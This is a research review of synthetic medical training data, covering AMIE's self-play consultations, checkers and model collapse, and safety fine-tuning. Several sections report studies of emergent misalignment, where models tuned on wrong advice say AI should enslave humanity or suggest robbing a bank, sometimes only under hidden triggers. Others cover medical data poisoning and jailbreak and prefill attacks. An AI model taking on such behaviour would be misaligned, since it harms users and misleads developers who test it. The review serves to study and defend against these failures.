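In one example from the preprint, the patient is a 55-year-old data entry clerk with carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist. Her vignette lists numbness, tingling and pain. After the first consultation, the critic suggested reassuring her early, asking which fingers were weak and checking whether moving her neck affected the symptoms. The doctor did all three in the second version.

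Tu and colleagues point out a more important flaw that the critic missed. The main advice should have been to see a doctor in person, who could judge how severe the problem was and rule out more worrying causes. The first version at least included advice to get an examination if the symptoms didn't improve in four to six weeks, but the revision removed it.

The example has another flaw, which the preprint doesn't mention. The vignette doesn't include weakness, so the patient's weak hand in the first version was made up. In the second version, the doctor asked which fingers were weak before the patient had mentioned any weakness, presumably because the earlier dialogue was still available. A model trained on this exchange could learn to assume symptoms that nobody has reported. The critic missed this error, though one example can't show how common such errors were.

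### AMIE against primary care physicians

The Nature study used 159 cases from Canada, India and the UK, each with a known diagnosis. A trained actor played each patient twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. The text chats lasted up to 20 minutes. Three specialists then rated both consultations in each case.

AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the physicians', whether the specialists counted only the first suggestion or all ten. AMIE also scored higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors' 26. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians in how often the two invented content or correctly judged whether a video or in-person consultation was needed. The preprint had reported similar results from 149 cases, with one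 specialist per case.

This is strong evidence that AMIE performed well under the test's conditions, but those conditions favored it. Physicians rarely take a full history by text chat. AMIE's longer and more structured answers could have raised its empathy ratings and revealed which consultations were its own. Only 13 of the cases involved no new disease, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

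The result is also weak evidence about the effect of the simulated training. AMIE was about as accurate when it diagnosed from the physicians' chats as from its own, so its advantage over them came from interpreting the answers, not from drawing them out. The simulated consultations may also have improved its interpretation, but so may the exam questions or the step-by-step reasoning that AMIE carried out before each reply.

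The closest thing to a before-and-after test concerns the inner loop. Tu and colleagues had AMIE score 1,142 simulated dialogues about common conditions before and after one round of criticism, and the revised versions scored higher on all four measures of consultation quality. AMIE's rankings of consultations from the physician study had agreed with a specialist's about as often as a second specialist's did, so its scores are some evidence of improvement. But AMIE had also written and criticised the dialogues it scored. The test doesn't show whether training on the revised dialogues made the next version of AMIE better.

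### Real patients, but a different AMIE

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched, ready to intervene. The study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints.

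The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. The preprint describes three cases in which they added or corrected something, including one where AMIE placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News, in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reports up to six such cases. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's journal publication in October.

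For the 98 patients who also attended their appointment, the team established a final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56 per cent of cases and in its top seven in 90 per cent. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it. This matters most for the 52 patients whose diagnosis was never confirmed by a test.

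The clinic version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 with no medical fine-tuning, and the team used simulated patients only to refine its prompts, so these results don't test the self-play training. A newer general model could evidently do useful work in a clinic without AMIE's original training.

Other recent work has extended AMIE's abilities in simulated settings. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) introduces a version for video calls. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* covers treatment over several visits and cautions that its findings don't show AMIE is ready for clinical care.

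### How a checker adds information

Theory gives good reason to think that checking can prevent collapse. A model may produce correct answers but be unable to distinguish them from its wrong ones, and a checker that can do so adds information the model lacks.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a small model trained to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its single best attempt was accurate to within 1 per cent for 20.2 per cent of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4 per cent of matrices. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2 per cent.

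Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. When the answers were unchecked, the new model was worse than the first, even with 10 million answers, 50 times the size of the original training set. They call this collapse, although it took only one round. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model could match the first even when the checker let through about half of the wrong answers.

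Their theory explains why an imperfect checker can be enough. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction φ of the correct answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. For a simple two-way classification with unlimited data, training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate stays below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

This is the point at which correct and wrong answers are equally common among those the checker accepts.

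For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 difficult questions about whether a patient needs urgent care, and 600 of its answers are wrong. Training on all 1,000 answers would teach the next model the wrong rule. A checker that accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones keeps 360 correct and 180 wrong. The threshold p* is 0.75, above the error rate of 0.6, so in theory the next model learns the right rule even though a third of its examples are wrong. A weaker checker that accepts 60 per cent of the correct answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones keeps 240 correct and 300 wrong, so training still fails.

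*Escaping Collapse* (2025) also argues that weak data is valuable for training language models. In Feng and colleagues' theory, a weak checker helps if the generator is already right more often than not, but it can't make up for a poor generator.

A more capable model is not always a better checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries and used Llama 3, which wrote better summaries, to select the training examples. This worked about as well as selecting at random. Llama 2's own selections worked better and produced a model that beat the original. Feng and colleagues attribute this improvement to the extra news articles, which added new information even without an outside checker. AMIE's web searches may have helped in a similar way.

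*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses retraining on synthetic data filtered by checkers that may be biased. In linear regression, whether a round of checked data improves the model depends on the checker's bias, how strictly it filters and how much synthetic data there is. A small bias might do little harm in one round but more over repeated rounds, because each later model would learn from examples that the same bias had selected.

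### Where this argument is weaker in medicine

AMIE's critic had outside information about the name of the disease. On most other points, including when to send a patient for an examination, it relied on the same medical knowledge as the doctor it was criticising. The carpal tunnel example shows what can happen when both overlook the same thing. Song and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that reviewed their own code.

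Even the diagnosis is correct only by construction, because AMIE generated the symptoms to fit the disease. If the model had learned the wrong presentation for that disease, it could generate a misleading patient and then reach the "right" diagnosis through the same error, and the filter would keep the dialogue. The web passages reduce this risk, but the paper does not report that any clinician checked the vignettes.

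Many medical decisions also have no single correct answer to check against. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether to order a scan or wait a week. Tu and colleagues wrote criteria for qualities such as empathy and professionalism, and they acknowledge that the critic could only be as good as those criteria. The simulation required the doctor to reach a diagnosis and a plan, although sometimes the right response in a text chat is to say that neither is possible yet.

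The greatest risk to rare content is a checker that works well on average but badly on unusual cases. In an invented example, a checker accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones for typical cases. For unusual cases, where the wrong answer often looks more plausible, it accepts 20 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones.

| Cases | Correct / wrong before checking | Correct / wrong after checking | Share correct, before and after |
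|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 800 / 100 | 760 / 20 | 89% → 97% |
| Unusual | 50 / 50 | 10 / 20 | 50% → 33% |
| All | 850 / 150 | 770 / 40 | 85% → 95% |

Checking makes the dataset as a whole look much better, but it reduces the share of unusual cases from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent, and most of those that remain have the wrong answer.

Two filters in AMIE's pipeline could have removed unusual cases. One was the screening of web passages, in which PaLM 2 was prompted to judge whether each passage was a good description of "common" symptoms, patients or management plans. An accurate passage about an unusual form of a disease could fail that test.

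The other filter removed dialogues in which AMIE missed the diagnosis, and those were probably the harder cases. Suppose AMIE had a 30 per cent chance of diagnosing a particular rare disease. With only two dialogues per round, both would be removed 49 per cent of the time. For a common disease with four dialogues and a 90 per cent success rate, all four would be removed one time in 10,000. The rare disease could return in a later round, but AMIE would get the least practice on the diseases it diagnosed least reliably. The critic's hints presumably helped some of these dialogues pass the filter.

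### What nobody measured

Neither paper reports how many dialogues the filter removed for each disease, or whether the symptoms, questions and patients became less varied from one round to the next. The comparison with physicians can't provide this information, since its 159 cases cover only a small part of the 5,230 conditions in each round. AMIE could have lost many unusual presentations and still done well in that comparison. Comparing the symptoms in each round's vignettes with those in the web passages would be an easy way to check.

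The simulated patients may not cover the full range of real ones. In the carpal tunnel example, the patient answers in complete sentences and even numbers her replies, which few real patients would do. Tu and colleagues supplemented the original transcripts partly because of their slang, ambiguity and broken grammar, but these are also part of how people describe being ill. In a separate test with simulated patients, they found that AMIE coped with many personalities but was less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. They didn't test whether the simulated training caused this or whether more of the original transcripts would have helped.

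## Wrong medical advice as training data and its effect on general behaviour

AMIE's filter was meant to keep failed consultations out of the training data. Training on wrong answers can make a model give wrong medical advice. Experiments since 2025 have found that models fine-tuned on wrong health advice can also start giving harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to health, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

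The effect of wrong medical advice on a model's general behaviour is a different problem from model collapse. One round of training is enough to cause it, without a later model learning from the damaged one. It can also occur when the training text is highly varied, because the fault is in the content of the answers.

### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), Nature Asia's Japanese press summary of their later Nature paper, reports that the tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never did. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the first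 study. One had secure code, and the other had the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, all written by language models. Individual examples can look fairly harmless. In one medical example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect blood donation, and the answer wrongly says the user can't donate for at least six months.

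Turner and colleagues tuned models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Some of the models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, while 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring rule as Turner and colleagues. A judge model rates each answer to a set of harmless questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish is not counted.

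Later work has also found this effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8 per cent of answers to questions outside the training subject were misaligned after medical training, compared with 27.3 per cent after sports training and 34.5 per cent after finance training.

### OpenAI's tests with correct and incorrect advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The subtly wrong answers had more technical detail and were harder to spot. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers separately. This was a single round of self-training, with the model instructed to produce the wrong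 answers.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong-advice sets made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on any of the correct sets did not, which rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because the grader treated absurd answers as incoherent, and obviously wrong data produced more of them.

The team scored answers to 44 prompts and counted only malicious, illegal or unethical content. Ten of the prompts were about health, so the test partly overlapped with the health-trained model's training. That overlap can't explain the results for models trained on other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

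Safety training beforehand made little difference. A version of GPT-4o without it became misaligned to a similar degree.

Wrong answers written by people had a much weaker effect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary GPT-4o on naturally occurring bad answers, including faulty maths solutions, misalignment stayed below 1 per cent unless the model had also become incoherent. Accidental errors may therefore be less dangerous than answers written to mislead, but these datasets didn't include synthetic medical answers with accidental errors.

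### How many wrong answers it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong examples, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75 per cent for insecure code, where the effect was mild. The team warns against assuming that shares below 25 per cent are safe.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tuned GPT-4o on similar mixtures and found a higher threshold. The table lists results for obviously wrong data first, then for subtly wrong data. The health percentages come from the published counts.

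| Share of wrong examples | Finance model: misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Health model: dangerous answers to health questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22.5 / 38.9 | 73 / 78 |
| 75% | 9.5 / 5.0 | 52 / 20 |
| 50% | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 |
| 25% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 10% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The paper has no usable figures for general misalignment after health training, because its table of those results repeats the finance results digit for digit. The table above also doesn't support the abstract's claim that 10 to 25 per cent wrong data dramatically harms performance. The code models did not become misaligned at any mixture tested.

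Even a small set of wrong advice can make a model misaligned if it isn't mixed with other data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned. A random 5 per cent of the set, or 295 examples, had about the same effect, but 1 per cent wasn't enough. All the Qwen and Llama models they tried became misaligned too.

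Diluting the harmful data can also hide the misalignment it causes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were unsafe, and all the unsafe ones were for seafood. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they changed the setting of a question about boredom from a road trip to a fishing trip. In another test, they mixed 20 per cent insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The model looked almost perfectly aligned on other prompts, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when it was prompted to answer in a code-like format.

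If wrong health advice works the same way, the problem would be especially serious for medical models, because medical settings would trigger it and those are the settings where the models are used. A developer who tested a model only on general questions could miss the problem and then deploy the model for medical use.

### Whether correct data reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it further on correct examples. After 120 examples of secure code, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5 per cent after 120 examples of correct health advice, a different subject from the original training. The model given health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so training on another subject mainly suppressed the spread of misalignment beyond code and left more of the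 original coding fault in place.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery with financial advice, after only 40 examples. Then they noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. It's unclear whether length affected OpenAI's result.

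Even extensive retraining on correct data may not remove all misalignment. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code model looked aligned on standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the code-like prompt. This rate is low, and far lower than without retraining.

### Why a narrow fault spreads

The leading explanation is that a general trait is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model could fit the training data by learning to be wrong only about health, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice, many of which it has seen in the fiction, satire and internet arguments used for pretraining. If the second is easier to learn, the model's behaviour on other subjects changes as a side effect.

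OpenAI's evidence for this comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The team named one feature the "toxic persona" because it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Misalignment also emerged when the team trained a reasoning model with only a numerical reward for wrong answers. A number carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that training drew on something already in the model.

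Some direct evidence suggests that the narrow solution is hard to find. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. But a narrow solution does exist. Paulo and colleagues report that other researchers reached one by penalising changes to the model's output.

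Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the trait isn't very general. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that had simply been told to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, although the content was the same.

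One result from a model trained on bad medical advice is hard to reconcile with the persona account. Removing the internal direction associated with the model's own misalignment cut its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. If both datasets had strengthened one shared trait, the second removal should also have lowered the rate.

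The correlation is less decisive than it looks, partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. For the medical data, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Still, together with the seafood result, their work makes a single switch to an evil character unlikely. The evidence better fits a tendency that spreads well beyond the training data but weakens with distance from it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark from November, still describes the cause as contested.

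### Defences tested in 2026

The best-known defence is inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the examples are less likely to change the model's general character, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that this worked on standard questions, but that misalignment could return with other instructions, including harmless ones to be truthful. In GPT-4.1, training on text that the model had generated itself reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent.

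*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds examples of a model describing itself to the training data. These examples and inoculation prompts reduced largely different kinds of misbehaviour. Combining them also reduced the misalignment that returned under instructions similar to the inoculation prompts.

Inoculation makes sense when a developer can't avoid rewarding some bad behaviour. It is of little use to someone building a medical dataset, because a developer who knows which answers are wrong can delete them, and an inoculated model would still have learned incorrect medical information.

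### Misinformation in pretraining data

Wrong medical content can also enter much earlier, in the raw text used for pretraining. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of a training collection with medical misinformation, or one million of 100 billion tokens, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful output rose by 4.8 per cent, yet the models matched clean ones on routine medical benchmarks. The harm was false medical content rather than bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, so the 0.001 per cent share can't be compared with the 25 per cent threshold. The team also built a screen that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical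 Practice* gives its precision as 81.3 per cent, so about one flagged passage in five was harmless.

### Checking synthetic medical answers

Experts can rule out the worst case by checking a small random sample. If a quarter of a dataset's answers were wrong, a random sample of 11 would include at least one wrong answer 96 per cent of the time. Detecting a 5 per cent error rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 answers. AlpaCare's clinician found one error in 50, which puts that dataset well below the level at which OpenAI saw misalignment from health advice. Errors may be concentrated in one specialty or batch, so each specialty and batch needs its own sample.

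The sample only helps if the reader can recognise subtle errors. One of the wrong answers that Ouyang and colleagues publish blames a drooping eyelid on stress and advises against seeing a doctor unless it becomes painful. The answer is fluent and reassuring, but following it could delay diagnosis of a neurological disorder. A knowledge graph might also miss the error, because the worst part is the advice to wait rather than a false link between a drug and a disease.

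In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the harmfulness classifier WildGuard almost perfectly separated good from bad career advice in an even mixture of the two. It would probably do worse on medical answers whose only fault is a wrong dose or a missed warning sign, because these errors are harder to detect. Repeated errors in one direction, such as playing down symptoms, deserve particular attention because they resemble the deliberately wrong datasets more than scattered errors do.

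The tuned model needs testing as well, and the usual tests can miss the problem. Benchmark scores didn't reveal the misinformation in Alber and colleagues' models. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on a standard test of whether a model answers harmful requests, because these models mostly misbehave on harmless requests. Safety data that teaches refusal isn't designed to prevent that misbehaviour.

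A more useful test would be to ask the model open-ended, harmless questions before and after tuning, both in plain form and in the format of its medical training data. Developers with access to a model's internals may get an earlier warning from OpenAI's toxic-persona feature. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the health advice in the training data was wrong, while the model's answers still showed no misalignment.

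## Variety in safety training data: one source or several

Removing wrong answers from a medical dataset doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the rest will be safe, because fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training even when every example is harmless. Developers therefore often add examples of safe behaviour. In the best controlled comparison, examples from a single source worked better than examples from several, although the results are stronger evidence against one way of pairing answers than against variety itself. It is still unknown how varied the data must be for a medical model.

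### How harmless tuning weakens safety

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on harmless data such as school maths problems or code. According to earlier studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. This looks like catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the skill the model loses.

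Some harmless examples damage a model's safety more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a study in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes damage from harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in a model's internal representation. A filter for toxic content would miss both kinds. Medical answers often contain lists, but these studies don't show whether this makes fine-tuning on medical data riskier.

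Real medical conversations may not be harmless. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score the 100,000 patient–doctor exchanges used to train ChatDoctor, and it rated only 27.68 per cent of the doctors' answers as relatively safe. The scoring rules cover harmful advice, overconfident diagnosis, misinformation, bias and practising medicine without a licence. The last rule probably partly explains the low figure, since a doctor may properly give a diagnosis online, but a model that gives the same diagnosis is practising without a licence.

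The team then trained two models on mixtures of 50,000 unscreened exchanges and a safety set of 45,000. GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten most of the answers in the safety set, and clinicians had reviewed 25,000 of them. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on PatientSafetyBench, a set of risky patient questions from *MedRiskEval* (2025), followed by a medical score based on physician-written criteria.

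| Share of training drawn from the safety set | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers / medical score (%) | Qwen3 8B: safe answers / medical score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 / 19.9 | 69.7 / 33.5 |
| 25% | 42.7 / 20.5 | 71.9 / 33.9 |
| 50% | 55.6 / 21.3 | 78.5 / 34.2 |
| 75% | 64.2 / 20.1 | 82.6 / 33.2 |
| 100% | 74.7 / 19.8 | 86.3 / 33.0 |

Shi and colleagues see a trade-off above 50 per cent, where safety keeps rising but the medical score falls. The medical scores differ by less than 1.5 points, though, so the peak could be due to chance. It is clearer that replacing every unscreened answer made both models much safer with little loss in medical score. These scores compare the mixtures with one another, not with the untuned models, so they don't measure how much the original conversations reduced safety.

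### Preference data from one model or several

Safety training often uses preference data, which pairs preferred answers with rejected ones. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested where these answers should come from. They first tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples, half of them about safety. They then trained each model on answers to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, changing only the source of the answers. In some versions, a reward model scored a pool of answers to pick the best and worst.

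The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of answers, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β(Δc − Δr)).

Here Δc is how much the log probability of the chosen answer has risen since training began, Δr is the same for the rejected answer, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, regardless of how the two answers differ.

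The table shows how often the trained models gave a fully harmful answer to 100 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Source of chosen and rejected answers | Average of six models (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best and worst | 14 | 16 | 29 |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22 | 30 | 39 |
| Original pairs labelled by people | 26 | 27 | 41 |
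| Best and worst from six models | 28 | 26 | 40 |
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 54 | 56 | 66 |
| A larger model's answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 55 | 50 | 68 |
| Dataset's preferred answer chosen, the model's own rejected | 57 | 64 | 68 |

All six models were safest after training on their own answers. A second set of 10,000 prompts gave the same overall result. With only 100 test requests, the lead over the 11-model pool could be due to chance for several models, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for chance to explain.

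The number of sources doesn't explain these results. The pool of 11 models did better on average than the pool of six, and GPT-4o's answers did badly in a setup with only two sources. In that setup, the source alone identifies the chosen answer, because it always comes from GPT-4o. In a pool, the same model can supply a good answer to one prompt and a bad answer to another.

This single round of training on the model's own answers also relied on a reward model for outside judgement, much as AMIE relied on its critic.

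The choice of source made little difference to general ability. In separate runs with 10,000 general prompts, each model's average over five tests varied by no more than two points, so the abstract's claim that data from several models "enhances" general performance has little support. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was an exception. All six models scored 4 to 11 points higher when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o than when they came from the model itself. That could matter in medicine, where misconceptions are common. The general and safety runs used different prompts, so the results don't show how much general ability the safest models kept.

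### Learning the style instead of the rule

Wang and colleagues think the models learned surface differences between the sources instead of learning what makes an answer safe. Suppose a user asks how to get opioids without a prescription. GPT-4o declines in polished paragraphs, while the student model's answer is clumsy and helps the user. The student can reduce the loss by making polished paragraphs more likely, without learning to decline. If both answers come from the student, they are more alike in style, so the decision to decline makes up more of the difference between them.

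Such a shortcut can quickly use up the training signal. In the formula, the strength of each update depends on 1 − σ(β(Δc − Δr)), which starts at 0.5. With β at 0.1, a gap of 50 between Δc and Δr reduces it to 0.007, about a seventy-fifth of its starting value. For a 200-token answer, raising the probability of each token by an average of 28 per cent creates that gap. A general shift in style could do this across thousands of pairs, leaving little pressure to learn anything else.

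Two observations fit this explanation. The training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's answers, but declined slowly with the model's own. A linear classifier also separated GPT-4o's chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, while the scores for self-written pairs overlapped. A model has little to learn from two answers that are too alike, and across all the datasets, models were safest when the pairs were moderately easy to separate.

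The surface difference remains unidentified. The attack success rate went from 51 per cent to 49 per cent when Wang and colleagues matched the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers, to 60 per cent when they removed stray formatting, and to 53 per cent when they kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. They tried these controls on the dataset's preferred answers, apparently with only one model, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

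A second safety measure counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a typical refusal phrase. By that measure, the 11-model pool did better than self-written data for five models and tied for the sixth. Models trained on their own answers therefore used refusal phrases less often, but they also gave fewer fully harmful answers. They may have offered safe alternatives, which would suit medicine, or given vague and useless replies.

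The full table of safety scores leaves out the models before preference training, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or only improved their safety by less. The test requests also weren't medical. The lesson for medical developers is to avoid always taking preferred answers from one model and rejected answers from another. Ordinary instruction tuning has no rejected answers, so it doesn't have this problem, and the result doesn't contradict the gain in factual recall from using several generators for the Brazilian guidelines.

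### Safety data built for medicine

*MedSafetyBench*, published by Han, Kumar and colleagues in 2024, bases its definition of medical safety on the American Medical Association's nine principles of medical ethics. Language models wrote requests that would breach each principle, along with safe answers. In an invented example for the confidentiality principle, a user requests help telling a patient's employer about a diagnosis, and the safe answer is a refusal that explains why. *Towards Safe Large Language Models for Medicine*, a workshop version of the work, reports that the medical models of the time readily complied with harmful requests. Han and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their examples made medical models safer while preserving their medical performance.

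Building a dataset from a list of principles makes its coverage deliberate but limits it to what the list includes. The association wrote these principles for doctors. Patients face other risks, such as trusting a confident but wrong diagnosis, so *MedRiskEval* added PatientSafetyBench.

Filtering generated requests can narrow coverage further. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese safety test, used five models to write 3,350 harmful questions based on medical ethics guidelines, then kept the 1,935 that at least two models refused to answer. This filter removes questions that aren't really harmful, but it also removes harmful ones that almost every model answers, which a safety dataset needs most.

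Aloe, a family of open medical models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, combines several kinds of variety in its training data. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2026) describes about two million examples for instruction tuning.

| Instruction data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public medical data, written by people | 925,000 |
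| Public medical data, written by GPT-4 or ChatGPT | 225,000 |
| Exam answers and cases expanded by Llama 3.1 70B | 420,000 |
| General tasks, such as coding and creative writing | 400,000 |

The general data was included to prevent both catastrophic forgetting and model collapse. Forgetting is the more relevant risk in a single round of tuning.

After instruction tuning, the team merged each model's parameters with those of the chat version released by Meta or Alibaba. They then did preference training with DPO, starting with about 103,000 medical pairs, 141,000 general pairs and 16,800 safety pairs. The final stage used only jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It included 61,000 examples covering seven topics and 20 jailbreak styles.

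The table gives attack success rates on an independent test with ten attack styles. The second figure in each cell is for requests about physical and mental health.

| Base model | Maker's chat version (%) | Aloe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 / 13 | 22 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 / 20 | 27 / 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 / 9 | 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14 / 8 | 8 / 5 |

With the same safety data, the large models became clearly safer, but the 8-billion-parameter model became less safe. One attack style, chain of utterances, succeeded 63 per cent of the time against the small Llama version of Aloe, up from 38 per cent against Meta's version. Its success rate against the large Llama version fell from 21 per cent to zero. So whether a given variety of examples is enough can depend on the model.

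These comparisons use the makers' versions as the baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of the safety data. Merging a model with Meta's version is unlikely to make it safer than that version, so preference training probably explains much of the large models' safety gains. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues didn't test training on fewer topics or jailbreak styles. Aloe's preference data came from many sources, which is some evidence that mixed sources can work, but nobody tested a single-source version.

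### Harmful answers from safe facts

A model can also infer harmful answers from safe training data. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Its training text falls into four categories.

| Direction | Safe outcome | Unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From drug to outcome | Drug A lowers blood pressure | Drug B causes heart failure |
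| From outcome to drug | Lower blood pressure can come from drug A | Heart failure can come from drug B |

Only the bottom-right category counts as harmful, because its text explains how to cause an injury. Li and colleagues trained small, 135-million-parameter models from scratch and removed that category from one model's pretraining text. That model could still learn that drug B causes heart failure, and it learned from the safe examples how to work backwards from an outcome to a drug. This fact and this skill are together enough to answer the harmful question.

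After safety tuning, every model refused direct harmful requests. But when the researchers supplied the first word of the answer, the filtered model gave the harmful information 30.6 per cent of the time. After more fine-tuning on harmless data, attacks succeeded 43.2 per cent of the time. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings was even less effective than filtering, with corresponding rates of 43 and 62 per cent.

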